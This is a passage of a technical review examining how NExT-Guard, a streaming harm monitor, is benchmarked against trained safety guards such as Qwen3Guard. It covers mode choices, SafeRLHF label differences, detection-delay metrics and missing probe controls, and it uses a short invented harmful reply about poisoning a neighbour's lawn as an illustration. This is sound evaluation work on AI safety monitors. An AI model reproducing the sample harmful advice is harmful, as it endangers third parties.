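| Aegis2.0 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 96.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Average | 84.4 | 85.3 | 92.3 |

Fang and colleagues say they used the guard's official protocol and mapped its outputs to binary labels. They don't specify how they mapped "controversial", but the scores leave little doubt that they followed the loose mode. On SimpleSafetyTests, an F1 of 96.9 means the parent flagged 94 of the 100 prompts, which is close to the Qwen team's 95 in loose mode and further from the 99 in strict mode.

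Switching from loose to strict mode raises the parent's average by 7.0 points, more than NExT-Guard's 6.4-point lead. In strict mode, the parent leads NExT-Guard by 1.5 points on prompts.

On answers, NExT-Guard still leads the parent's strict-mode average of 81.1 by 3.2 points, but this lead again depends on SafeRLHF. Without that test, the parent leads 86.4 to 82.1.

The same calculation is possible for all six Qwen3Guard models, using the scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*:

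| Guard | Prompts, loose | Prompts, strict | Answers, loose | Answers, strict | Answers, strict, without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B-Gen | 85.3 | 91.6 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen | 85.3 | 92.0 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 85.3 | 92.3 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B-Stream | 85.4 | 89.4 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream | 84.7 | 90.7 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 84.6 |
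| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 84.9 | 90.3 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 84.3 |

NExT-Guard's corresponding averages are 90.8 on prompts, 84.3 on answers and 82.1 on answers without SafeRLHF. On prompts, all three sizes of the post-hoc guard, including the 0.6-billion-parameter one, score higher than NExT-Guard in strict mode. The best streaming version scores 0.1 points lower than NExT-Guard. On answers, NExT-Guard scores higher than all six guards when SafeRLHF is included and lower than all six when it is excluded.

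### Is strict mode a fair choice?

Strict mode may have an unfair advantage here because it happens to match the labels of these tests. Loose mode does much better on OpenAI Moderation, which is not in the comparison. A researcher who picks the better mode after seeing the test labels is fitting the guard to the test.

However, NExT-Guard also uses labels to choose and weight its features. An operator with the same labelled texts could run the parent on them and choose the mode that agrees better with the labels. If those texts follow the same policies as the tests, the operator would choose strict mode, which gives the parent the higher score on five of the six tests. Choosing between two modes uses far less information from the labels than choosing 32 features out of tens of thousands.

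The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also gives scores for a version of Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen trained without the "controversial" label, to measure that label's effect. This version answers only "safe" or "unsafe", so its scores don't depend on a choice of mode. It scored 86.1 on Aegis, 86.6 on Aegis2.0 and 99.0 on SimpleSafetyTests. Its average of 90.6 is practically the same as NExT-Guard's 90.8. On answers, it averaged 80.1 with SafeRLHF included and 86.2 without it.

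*Predict, Don't React* reports the two modes more openly, with strict and loose scores in separate rows for each size of Qwen3Guard-Stream, so readers can see how much of any lead depends on the mode. Its scores for these guards match the Qwen team's to the decimal. They were probably copied, so the match doesn't independently confirm the Qwen team's results.

### Comparing scores from two papers

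These recalculations combine NExT-Guard's scores from one paper with strict-mode scores from another. They are weaker evidence than results from running all the guards on the same texts, because two teams may use different samples, prompts or software settings.

Both papers report baseline scores for the same twelve guards on the same six tests, which partly shows how large such differences are. In 71 of the 72 cases, Fang and colleagues report a score 0.5 to 1.5 points lower than the Qwen team's (the loose-mode score for Qwen3Guard). The parent's prompt scores are 0.9 points lower on average. If its strict-mode scores were lower by the same amount, it would average 91.4 on prompts, still slightly ahead of NExT-Guard. Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream would fall to about 90, slightly behind NExT-Guard.

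The differences all run in the same direction, which is unusual. When two teams run the same guards separately, some scores normally come out higher and others lower. A single cause, such as a difference in how the researchers handled the guards' outputs, could lower all of them, but the guards have quite different output formats and Fang and colleagues mention no such cause. The shift is too small to affect the SafeRLHF result, but it makes it more important to know exactly how they obtained the baseline scores.

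The strict-mode scores also give little support to the claim that trained streaming guards suffer from "severe overfitting". If Qwen3Guard-Stream had learned mainly to react to keywords from its training data, it should do much worse than the post-hoc version on other test sets. At equal size and in strict mode, it is between 1.4 and 3.4 points behind, and some of this gap is unavoidable because it judges unfinished text. However, the tests may resemble its training data too closely to reveal overfitting.

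### SafeRLHF scores vary with how researchers build the test

One possible explanation for the 88.8 is that "SafeRLHF" refers to different test sets in different papers. The full-answer results in *SentGuard* show how much this could matter. Its researchers ran several of the same guards on a test that they also call Safe-RLHF, and they cite the same dataset paper as the Qwen team does. The table sets their scores beside the Qwen team's, with strict mode for Qwen3Guard:

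| Guard | SafeRLHF, Qwen team | SafeRLHF, SentGuard team | BeaverTails, Qwen team | BeaverTails, SentGuard team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 70.5 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 64.2 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 45.2 | 88.7 | 67.9 | 67.7 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 42.5 | 86.3 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

The two teams' scores differ by at most 2.3 points on BeaverTails and are about as close on XSTest and WildGuardTest. On SafeRLHF, however, every guard scores 23 to 44 points higher in the SentGuard team's results. Since the guards are the same and the scores on the other three tests are close, the SafeRLHF difference must come from which answers each team chose or the rule it used to label them.

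Among the scores in SentGuard's test, NExT-Guard's 88.8 would equal LlamaGuard3's and fall below those of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B.

Using different annotations could produce such different results from the same dataset. One researcher might use SafeRLHF's safety labels for individual answers, while another might use its comparisons and count the less safe answer in each pair as unsafe and the other as safe.

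Take 1,000 pairs. In 400 of them one answer is harmful, in 300 both are, and in 300 neither is. A perfect guard flags all 1,000 harmful answers and scores 100 on the individual labels. Under the pairwise rule, only 700 of its alarms are correct: 400 from the mixed pairs and 300 from the pairs in which both answers are harmful. The rule also labels 1,000 answers unsafe, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 700}{1{,}000 + 1{,}000} = 0.70.$$

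A guard that judges one answer at a time could hardly reach 88.8 on such labels. The pairwise rule would always label exactly half of the answers unsafe, the same share as in Liu and colleagues' sample. But deliberate balancing would also produce that share, and there is no direct evidence that any of these teams used the pairwise rule.

Fang and colleagues report baseline scores on SafeRLHF close to the Qwen team's, so they appear to have run the baselines on the Qwen team's version of the test. A different version could therefore explain NExT-Guard's lead only if they scored their own monitor on one version and the other guards on another. Their appendix gives no sign of this. It describes running the released streaming guards with their default settings and the post-hoc guards with their official prompts, but it doesn't identify the SafeRLHF sample or the labels used, so it doesn't rule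 out a mix-up.

### Calibration, threshold or better detection

If all the guards were given the same test, NExT-Guard may still have gained an advantage from its calibration set. Fang and colleagues don't name the datasets it contains, but SafeRLHF's training split may be among them.

Training on the same source as the test can make a very large difference. When Li, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LlamaGuard3 this way, it gained 33 points, which is more than NExT-Guard's lead on SafeRLHF. But fine-tuning changes far more of a guard than NExT-Guard's calibration does, so NExT-Guard would probably gain less.

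NExT-Guard does worse than Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream on BeaverTails, even though the BeaverTails training split may also have been in the calibration set. This seems to count against the explanation, but calibration would help most where a dataset's labels differ most from the guards' usual policies. Existing guards already agree fairly well with the BeaverTails labels and badly with the SafeRLHF labels. If SafeRLHF supplied a large part of the calibration texts, its labels would also have had more influence on which features were kept.

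SafeRLHF takes its prompts from BeaverTails, so the training split of one dataset could contain prompts from the test split of the other. The main version of NExT-Guard has only 32 features and their weights to fit, so it can't memorise many examples. The random forest in NExT-Guard* uses 10,000 features and could benefit more from any overlap.

The unreported threshold may also explain some of the gains. A lower threshold raises F1 if a dataset's annotators label more answers unsafe than the guards do. Strict mode has a similar effect on Qwen3Guard, raising the six models' SafeRLHF scores by 1.1 to 6.3 points.

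A low threshold could not produce an F1 of 88.8 by itself on a balanced test. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, a guard needs a recall of at least 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of at most 25 per cent to reach that score. Flagging every answer would earn only 67. For this always-unsafe rule to score 88.8, the unsafe share $p$ would have to satisfy

$$\frac{2p}{1+p} = 0.888, \qquad p = \frac{0.888}{2 - 0.888} \approx 0.80.$$

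So unless about 80 per cent of the test answers were unsafe, NExT-Guard must have separated safe answers from unsafe ones fairly well, according to the labels Fang and colleagues used.

The remaining possible explanation is that NExT-Guard detects harm better, but it shows no improvement on BeaverTails, where the prompts and the answering models are so similar that a general improvement in detection should also appear. A monitor that reads a guard's hidden states could catch harms the guard lets pass if those states contain information missing from its final verdict, perhaps because the developer trained the guard to apply a narrower policy.

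A second experiment by Fang and colleagues is also evidence against attributing the gains to the guard's hidden states. They replaced the parent guard with plain Qwen3-8B and tested features from layers 9, 18 and 27. With features from layers 18 and 27, F1 was between 80 and 85 on Aegis2.0, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. A general-purpose model with a few weighted features therefore scored at least 80 on SafeRLHF, where no guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* scored above 70.5.

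Whatever raises the SafeRLHF score must therefore work without a guard as the backbone, so knowledge that only a trained guard has can't be the main cause. The calibration labels, the threshold and the test version can affect both experiments in the same way. Of the four explanations, calibration on SafeRLHF's own labels and a difference in the test version fit the evidence best, but the published details aren't enough to choose between them.

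### How to tell the explanations apart

The most informative check would be to run NExT-Guard and its parent on one published list of SafeRLHF answers and labels. If the parent scored about 93, as SentGuard reports, NExT-Guard's 88.8 would be a drop from its parent's score. If the parent scored about 70 and NExT-Guard still scored 88.8, the gain could not be due to a difference in test versions.

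They could then repeat the calibration without any texts from SafeRLHF or BeaverTails, changing nothing else. A fall in F1 to around 70 would show that the lead depended on the dataset's own labels. An operator could still make use of this dependence by calibrating on texts labelled under its own policy, but the result would be weak evidence of how NExT-Guard compares with trained guards that get no such texts.

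To test the threshold's effect, the researchers could choose one value on texts outside the six tests and use it for all six. They could also report recall at several false-positive rates. If NExT-Guard kept its lead after all these changes, better detection would become the most plausible explanation.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that would help here. Its streaming monitor is trained on each dataset's training split, so the paper also adapts the competing post-hoc and streaming guards to that split, using small sets of added weights. These baselines include LlamaGuard4, SentGuard and both versions of Qwen3Guard-8B, and the test datasets include BeaverTails and Aegis2.0. The paper also fits two baselines that read hidden states, Kelp and SIREN, to the same language model as its own monitor. This prevents a monitor from scoring higher merely because it alone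 was trained on data labelled by the test's rules.

Fang and colleagues tested the released guards without such adaptation. This comparison is reasonable for an operator who wants to install a guard as it is, but less suitable for deciding whether SAE features work better than trained classifiers, because only NExT-Guard may have had access to labels from the test datasets. Fang and colleagues also did not include a dense probe fitted to the calibration labels.

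### Details missing from the comparison

A team that wanted to reproduce the table would need several details that Fang and colleagues don't give:

- the datasets in the calibration set, and how many texts come from each
- the sizes, unsafe shares and exact versions of the six test splits
- how they treated Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts and the unclear cases in Aegis2.0
- the threshold, and whether it was the same for every test.

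The team would also have to guess which SAE to use. The appendix's general rule for labels is to convert each benchmark's official labels to safe or unsafe, but this can be done in more than one way for a dataset such as SafeRLHF, which has more than one kind of safety annotation.

Fang and colleagues print a ± value beside each score without explaining what it measures. It might be the variation between random draws of calibration texts, between training runs of the random forest, or between resampled versions of the test set. A released classifier such as Qwen3Guard-Stream gives nearly the same scores every time it reads the same text, so its ± value would be close to zero across repeated runs but larger across resampled test sets. Neither value would include uncertainty about the threshold, the calibration data or the version of SafeRLHF, each of which could affect the scores more than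 chance does.

### Stated limits and the state of replication

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated mainly Qwen models, to keep the comparisons controlled. They have not systematically adapted NExT-Guard to other post-hoc guards, and they leave for later work why certain combinations of its parts perform best. These limits fit poorly with the abstract's description of the method as "a universal and scalable paradigm". Replacing the parent with Qwen3-8B doesn't widen the evidence much, since Qwen3Guard is itself built on Qwen3.

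As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a rerun of NExT-Guard. ICML accepted the paper, but reviewers don't normally repeat experiments. The abstract on the conference's site still includes the claim that NExT-Guard outperforms both post-hoc and streaming guards. The title apparently makes a weaker claim than before, since *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) cites the proceedings version without the words "Training-Free".

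*PGuard* (2026) describes NExT-Guard among related guards, but several recent comparisons leave it out. Neither Wei and colleagues nor *SentGuard* includes it as a baseline, although both test Qwen3Guard-Stream.

A fairer rerun could follow *Run One, Get Two* (2026), which compared three streaming monitors (its own ToRA, Qwen3Guard-Stream and a probe called SingProbe) after setting each one's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected 84.7 per cent of 813 unsafe answers from the Qwen team's public test data, ToRA 83.6 per cent and SingProbe 71.8 per cent. At 1 per cent, ToRA was within 1.5 percentage points of Qwen3Guard-Stream and 11 points ahead of SingProbe.

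The researchers also tested the monitors on a second benchmark, SingStreamBench, using AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. SingProbe came first with 98.6 per cent, followed by Qwen3Guard-Stream with 94.5 and ToRA with 92.8. The weakest monitor on one test was the strongest on the other, so ranking NExT-Guard against the trained guards would require several unrelated test sets, even if the comparison were rerun with matched thresholds.

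## Whether the monitors stop at the right token

An F1 score for whole answers measures whether a guard raised an alarm, but not when it did so. Suppose a user asks how to get back at a neighbour and the model replies: "Neighbours can be maddening. Talk to him first if you can. If that fails, pour weedkiller over his lawn at night. Wear gloves so that you leave no traces."

With each word as one token, the answer has 29 tokens and turns harmful at the fifteenth, "pour". Three monitors stop it at different points, and the application holds back the token that sets off the alarm:

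| Monitor | Stops at | Token | Delay | Tokens of the harmful passage shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | "maddening" | 4 | −11 | 0 |
| Timely | "weedkiller" | 16 | +1 | 1 |
| Late | "traces" | 29 | +14 | 14 |

For F1, each monitor has made one correct detection. They differ in detection delay, which is the position $a$ of the first alarm minus the position $o$ of the onset, the first token that human annotators mark as unsafe:

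$$d = a - o.$$

A positive delay is the number of tokens the user can read from the harmful passage before the answer stops. A negative delay means the guard cut off harmless text, in this case the advice to talk to the neighbour.

### NExT-Guard's timing test

Fang and colleagues sampled 300 answers with easily located unsafe passages from their benchmarks. Human annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens, and the first marked token counted as the onset. The researchers then ran NExT-Guard, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B on the answers and recorded the position of each guard's first alarm as a share of the answer's length. In the weedkiller answer, the onset is at 52 per cent and the early monitor's alarm is at 14 per cent.

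NExT-Guard's alarms peak at about the same place as the onsets, and their distributions have a similar shape. The two trained guards raise far more of their alarms near the beginning. Fang and colleagues show this in a chart but don't report an average delay or a count of early, late and missing alarms.

They conclude that NExT-Guard tends to stop an answer near the point where it becomes harmful. But two distributions can match even if the individual alarms are far from their onsets:

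| Answer | Onset | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 70% | 10% |

These alarms have the same distribution as the onsets, but they miss the onsets in their own answers by 40 percentage points on average. A program that picked stopping points at random from the list of onsets, without reading the answers, would also match the distribution well. Fang and colleagues had the alarm and onset positions for each answer, so they could have reported the delays directly.

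The finding about the trained guards is more certain. If a guard raises more alarms in the first tenth of the answers than there are onsets there, some of those alarms must have come before the onset in the same answer. The chart doesn't show how many alarms were early, or by how many tokens.

Measuring positions as a share of length also hides the size of the errors in tokens. An error of five percentage points is 3 tokens in a 60-token answer and 30 tokens in a 600-token one. *SentGuard* reports that its monitor had read an average of 26.7 per cent of an unsafe BeaverTails answer at its first alarm, but only 4.7 per cent of an unsafe WildGuardTest answer. Stopping there saved an average of 64 and 451 tokens respectively, which implies average lengths of roughly 87 and 473 tokens. The first alarm therefore came after about 22 or 23 tokens on both datasets.

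### What the test leaves out

Choosing answers in which the harm is easy to locate favours explicit phrases, such as the name of a poison or a direct instruction. NExT-Guard's features suit such phrases because the calibration selects features by their highest activation on any single token. An answer that gradually encourages someone with an eating disorder to eat less may have no clear point where the harm begins, so it would probably not be among the 300 answers.

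The trained guards also learned different labelling conventions from the annotators', but this doesn't readily explain their early alarms. SCM's training labels mark every content word in a harmful sentence, so they would mark "fails" in the weedkiller answer, one token before the onset. But SCM stops only after four harmful tokens, so if it reproduced its labels perfectly, it would stop at "lawn", four tokens after the onset. To stop before the harmful sentence, SCM must have flagged words that its own labelling method would mark as benign.

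Raising a guard's threshold delays some alarms and removes others, so Qwen3Guard-Stream would also stop later at a higher setting. Fang and colleagues ran the trained guards with their default settings and NExT-Guard with a threshold they don't report. A fairer test would first set all three guards to the same false-positive rate on safe answers.

All 300 answers contain harm, so the test can't measure how often a guard stops a safe answer. Fang and colleagues don't report this rate for NExT-Guard anywhere else.

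### Keyword overfitting or a correct forecast?

Fang and colleagues interpret the early alarms as a sign of keyword overfitting, which they attribute to guards trained on token-level labels. They also show examples of answers that Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream stops too soon. In some of these, the guard saw only the answer, so a suspicious request can't have caused the alarm. However, they chose the examples and don't say how common such errors are.

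StreamGuard, the forecasting guard from *Predict, Don't React*, is meant to raise some of its alarms early. The paper's timing measure therefore counts an alarm as on time if it comes at or before the end of the first unsafe sentence, however early. By this measure, the early monitor in the weedkiller example succeeds.

An alarm before the onset of harm can prevent exposure that a later one would not, because real guards miss some harmful passages and detect others late. If a guard could be relied on to detect harm as soon as it appeared, waiting until the onset would be better, since the user would have read nothing harmful and the guard would have more text to base its decision on.

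Overfitting and forecasting both produce early alarms on harmful answers, so the alarms on these 300 answers could come from either. They should differ on safe answers. A guard that overfits to the word "kill" will also stop many harmless answers about killing computer processes, while a good forecaster will let most of them pass because the surrounding text makes a harmful continuation unlikely.

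### Safe answers with the same words

The deciding measurement is therefore how often a guard raises early alarms on safe answers that resemble harmful ones. Researchers could choose safe answers with similar vocabulary to test whether the guard reacts to keywords, or with similar openings to test how well it predicts harm from the start of an answer.

Matching answers by their opening is the stricter test. Two answers to the same prompt might share their first 20 tokens, after which one gives instructions for a crime and the other explains why the plan is a bad idea. A streaming guard receives identical text up to token 20, so it has to give both answers the same scores up to that point, and an alarm at token 12 would stop both.

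An early alarm is a prediction about how often answers with the same opening become harmful. To test it, researchers could have the protected model continue that opening many times, label the completed answers and count the safe ones that the monitor would have stopped.

None of these teams has published such a test, but two existing datasets come close. XSTest includes safe answers that share much of their wording with unsafe requests. *SentGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream flagged 3.8 per cent of these answers, the lowest rate of the eight guards tested. SentGuard flagged 4.6 per cent and LlamaGuard3-8B flagged 15.2 per cent. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guard, flagged 11.7 per cent.

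The other dataset, StreamSafe, includes safe and unsafe answers to the same or similar harmful requests:

| Guard | Safe StreamSafe answers flagged at some point |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 12.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 45.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.2% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 59.4% |

SentGuard's rate was about 4.8 per cent, going by its published average, but training on StreamSafe gave it an advantage. The other three guards in the table are post-hoc guards that the researchers ran on unfinished answers, and these guards overreacted far more often than the streaming guard that Fang and colleagues criticise.

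These results are hard to reconcile with "severe overfitting" in Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, because a guard that judged mainly by keywords should do badly on XSTest. In FreoStream's tests, however, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 28.4 per cent of the sensitive but harmless cases. Keyword reactions may be more common in the small version or on harder material. NExT-Guard has no published results on any of these tests, so there is no evidence that it would do better.

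*Predict, Don't React* also reports false-alarm rates on XSTest, which are almost the same for StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream at 8 billion parameters, at 4.5 and 4.6 per cent. The 4.6 per cent is for Qwen3Guard's strict mode, and its rate in loose mode is 5.4 per cent. Strict mode counts more verdicts as alarms than loose mode, so its rate should never be lower. This inconsistency casts doubt on small differences in these results.

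### The price of earlier alarms

An ablation of StreamGuard shows the trade-off between early alarms and false ones within a single design. To make training targets, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each for a partial answer and scored all 16 for harm. The standard version learns to predict the mean of these scores. Two variants learn to predict the highest or the lowest score instead:

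| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Mean score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

When the guard's target is the highest score among the continuations, it treats an opening as dangerous if even one continuation is harmful. It catches more harm on time than the standard version but also stops 1.5 times as many safe answers. A timing figure without a false-positive rate can therefore make a guard look better when it has only become more likely to stop any answer.

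The guard's results also depend on which models write the continuations. With Llama 3 8B as the only source, the guard stopped 93.8 per cent of the unsafe answers on time and had a false-positive rate of 5.2 per cent. With Qwen2.5 7B alone, it stopped 85.9 per cent on time and had a false-positive rate of 4.4 per cent. The researchers warn that a model that refuses too readily can make an opening look safer than it is.

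### The Qwen team's test of detection delay

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* measures timing against the first unsafe sentence that annotators marked in each answer. In nearly 86.0 per cent of 813 answers, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first alarm within that sentence.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the annotated sentence is the first sentence in 91 per cent of cases, according to *Predict, Don't React*, which uses the same 813 answers. A program that stopped every answer at its second token would therefore score about 91 per cent on the Qwen team's measure and 100 per cent on the StreamGuard team's. The test can detect guards that stop late or miss harm altogether, but it is poor at detecting guards that stop too soon.

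The two papers together allow a rough estimate of how often alarms come too early. In the StreamGuard paper's tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised an alarm at or before the end of the annotated sentence in 87.9 to 91.0 per cent of the answers, depending on its size and mode. The alarm came within the sentence in 86.0 per cent, which leaves 2 to 5 per cent in which it came before the sentence. Such an early alarm was possible only in the 9 per cent of answers with a later onset, so Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped between about a fifth and just over half of those answers too soon.

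That would support Fang and colleagues' observation that the guard often stops early, but not their explanation. The estimate is uncertain because it combines two separate runs and rests on only about 73 answers. The Qwen team also doesn't specify which size or mode produced its figure.

The Qwen team tested Qwen3Guard-Stream on another 569 texts from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before the final answer. It detected the harm "within the first 128 tokens" in about 66.8 per cent of them. The team presents this as a measure of latency, so the limit probably runs from the onset of the harm, but the wording could also mean from the start of the text. If it runs from the onset, a user who could see the thinking might read close to a hundred words of harmful text before the alarm. The team attributes the weaker result to the informal, unstructured style of these texts.

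### StreamGuardBench and SentGuard

StreamGuardBench, the benchmark that Li, Wu and colleagues built for Kelp, gives each answer a single label and doesn't mark where the harm begins. A large difference between a guard's last-token F1 and its any-token F1 shows that the guard changes its verdict during an answer. LlamaGuard3, for example, scored 0.25 on S-Eval by its last verdict and 0.45 when an alarm at any token counted. It must have flagged many answers partway through and later labeled them safe, but the scores don't show whether those alarms came at the harmful passages.

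Li, Wu and colleagues also estimated how much harm Kelp prevents. Without a guard, 16.5 per cent of the protected model's answers were harmful. With Kelp, the share fell to 3.1 per cent when they used its last verdict and to 2.0 per cent when they counted any alarm. In both cases, they replaced the whole of each flagged answer with a refusal. In a live stream, the user would already have seen everything before the alarm, so the 2.0 per cent figure applies only if the system can take back what it has shown.

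*SentGuard* counts sentences from the start of the answer, not from the onset. On average across the paper's five benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream caught 69.6 per cent of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 9.3 per cent of safe ones at some point. SentGuard caught 90.5 per cent of the unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41 per cent of the safe ones.

The measure counts whether a guard stops an unsafe answer within its first two sentences. That is only about 20 tokens, because the researchers split answers at punctuation marks into pieces of about ten tokens. If an answer becomes harmful in its fifth sentence, a guard scores better by stopping it three sentences too soon than by waiting for the harm. This may affect the results on StreamSafe in particular, where Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream caught 36.9 per cent of unsafe answers within two sentences but 90.9 per cent within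 six. The researchers had located the first unsafe sentence when they built StreamSafe, so they could have counted from there.

In an ablation, adding partial answers to SentGuard's training raised the share of unsafe WildGuardTest answers caught in the first sentence from 53.9 to 83.5 per cent, and the share caught within four sentences from 70.8 to 92.6 per cent. The researchers argue that this is more than a shift in the threshold because the gain persists later in the answer, but a lower threshold would also raise detection at every point. The ablation doesn't include the false-positive rate of the version trained only on complete answers, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

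### Why the figures can't be ranked

The headline results are 86.0 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream, 92.6 per cent for StreamGuard and 90.5 per cent for SentGuard. They look comparable, but each counts something different. Applied to the weedkiller answer, the measures favour different monitors:

| Measure | Early | Timely | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm anywhere (F1 for whole answers) | success | success | success |
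| Alarm within the first unsafe sentence (Qwen team) | failure | success | failure |
| Alarm by the end of that sentence (StreamGuard team) | success | success | failure |
| Alarm within the first two sentences (SentGuard team) | success | failure | failure |

With the timely monitor, the user reads only one word of the harmful passage, but the monitor fails SentGuard's measure because the harm doesn't begin until the third sentence. The early monitor raises its alarm at "maddening" and passes that measure.

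The choice of texts can affect a guard's score as much as the choice of measure. On SentGuard's measure, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream's scores range from 36.9 per cent on StreamSafe to 92.0 per cent on Safe-RLHF. The guards also ran at different false-positive rates, and the Qwen team's 813 answers include no safe ones, so they can't be used to calculate that rate.

A shared test would need many answers that turn harmful late, such as a long story or technical explanation that becomes dangerous halfway through. It would also need matched safe answers, so that researchers could set every monitor to the same false-positive rate before comparing delays. They could then report how many answers each monitor stopped early, how many it missed, and how many harmful tokens the user saw before it stopped the rest.

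## Whether the sparse autoencoder is what helps

NExT-Guard reads a language model's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and uses labels on whole texts to choose among the SAE's features. One could instead train a dense probe directly on the same hidden states and labels. If the probe worked equally well, the SAE would add nothing to detection, though it might still make alarms easier to explain. Fang and colleagues report no such probe, so we can't tell from their scores whether the SAE helps.

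Kelp, one of the guards in the comparison, reads hidden states without an SAE. But it also differs from NExT-Guard in its training texts, its recurrent memory and how it learns its weights, and any of these could explain a gap between their results.

### A feature is a linear probe with a gate

The two kinds of monitor have more in common than their names suggest. With $w_j$ for row $j$ of the encoder matrix, an active feature of a TopK SAE has the value

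$$z_{t,j} = w_j \cdot (h_t - b_{\text{pre}}),$$

which is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state plus a constant. In the toy SAE with the hidden state $(2, 2)$, the one active feature had the value 2.2. A dense probe with the weights 0.6 and 0.8 and the constant −0.6 gives the same number, $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 2 - 0.6 = 2.2$.

NExT-Guard's risk score adds up several of these sums. While the same selected features stay active, the score equals the output of a single dense probe with the weight vector $\sum_j s_j w_j$. When a feature is inactive, the SAE sets its value to exactly zero, whereas a dense probe would still add a small positive or negative amount.

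This gate could help a streaming monitor. A dense probe's score fluctuates at every token of a harmless answer, and over 500 tokens the largest fluctuation may cross the threshold. NExT-Guard's score is zero at any token where none of its 32 features is active. The SAE also supplies a list of candidate directions, and choosing 32 of them may take fewer labels than fitting the 4,096 weights of a dense probe on Qwen3-8B. But the SAE loses part of the hidden state, and the selected features may not cover a harm that a dense probe could learn to detect.

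### The missing experiment

A proper control would keep NExT-Guard's backbone, layer, calibration texts, template and mask. It would compare four monitors, which differ only in what they read and how they get their weights:

| Input | Weights from class averages | Weights from gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | difference of means | dense logistic probe |
| SAE features | NExT-Guard | logistic regression on SAE features |

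The difference of means is the closest dense counterpart to NExT-Guard. Researchers would average the hidden states over all the tokens of a text $Y$ to get one vector $\bar{h}(Y)$, and then subtract the average for safe texts from the average for unsafe ones:

$$w = \frac{1}{N_{\text{unsafe}}}\sum_{Y\,\text{unsafe}} \bar{h}(Y) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{Y\,\text{safe}} \bar{h}(Y).$$

The score at token $t$ is $w \cdot h_t$. If the averages were $(2, 3)$ for unsafe texts and $(1, 1)$ for safe ones, $w$ would be $(1, 2)$, and a token with the hidden state $(2, 2)$ would score 6. This monitor doesn't require gradient descent, so it is training-free in the same sense as NExT-Guard.

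A dense logistic probe would learn its weights from the same labels. Because one alarm is enough to stop an answer, its training can apply the label of the whole text to the highest-scoring token:

$$p(Y) = \text{sigmoid}\big(b + \max_t\, w \cdot h_t\big).$$

Training with cross-entropy then raises the highest score in unsafe texts and lowers it in safe ones. The fourth monitor would be trained the same way on the SAE features.

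The researchers would set all four thresholds on the same held-out texts, for example so that each monitor stops 1 per cent of safe answers, and compare recall and detection delay on the test sets. If the monitors that use hidden states did as well as those that use SAE features, the SAE would add nothing to detection. If both SAE monitors did better, Fang and colleagues would have the evidence they need that the SAE helps. A gap between the monitors trained by gradient descent and those that were not would show how much accuracy NExT-Guard gives up by avoiding that training. Most of the computation is in running the backbone over the texts, which NExT-Guard's calibration requires anyway.

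### Layers and backbones

Fang and colleagues did vary other parts of the method. Moving the SAE from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1 by roughly 20 points on average across Aegis2.0, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, and layer 27 did about as well as layer 18. They conclude that the middle and late layers hold most of the information that separates safe from unsafe text.

If layer 18 scores between 80 and 85, layer 9 must score in the low to middle 60s. That is no better than the always-unsafe rule, which would score about 67 on SafeRLHF and 71 on BeaverTails. The layer-9 monitor may therefore have detected very little. This could be because the hidden states at that depth don't yet contain enough about meaning, or because the SAE for that layer is poor. A dense probe at each layer would distinguish between these two causes.

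Plain Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 80 to 85 on the same datasets, which is better evidence of where the signal comes from. NExT-Guard's main results, with the guard as backbone, are in the same range on BeaverTails (81.2) and on the answers in Aegis2.0 (82.9). Only its 88.8 on SafeRLHF is higher, by about 4 points or more. Most of what NExT-Guard detects therefore doesn't depend on the guard's safety training. This weakens the paper's central claim that streaming detection is an ability "already latent" in post-hoc guards, since a general-purpose model has most of the same ability once someone uses labels to pick the features.

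Fang and colleagues also compare the weighted sum with the random forest of NExT-Guard*. The weighted sum averaged 90.8 on prompts and 84.3 on answers, and the random forest averaged 90.4 and 82.0. They infer that the method's robustness comes from the features, not from how it combines them. But both versions use SAE features and the same kind of labels, so similar scores would be just as likely if the useful information were already in the hidden states and the SAE only preserved it.

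### Strong baselines on 113 datasets

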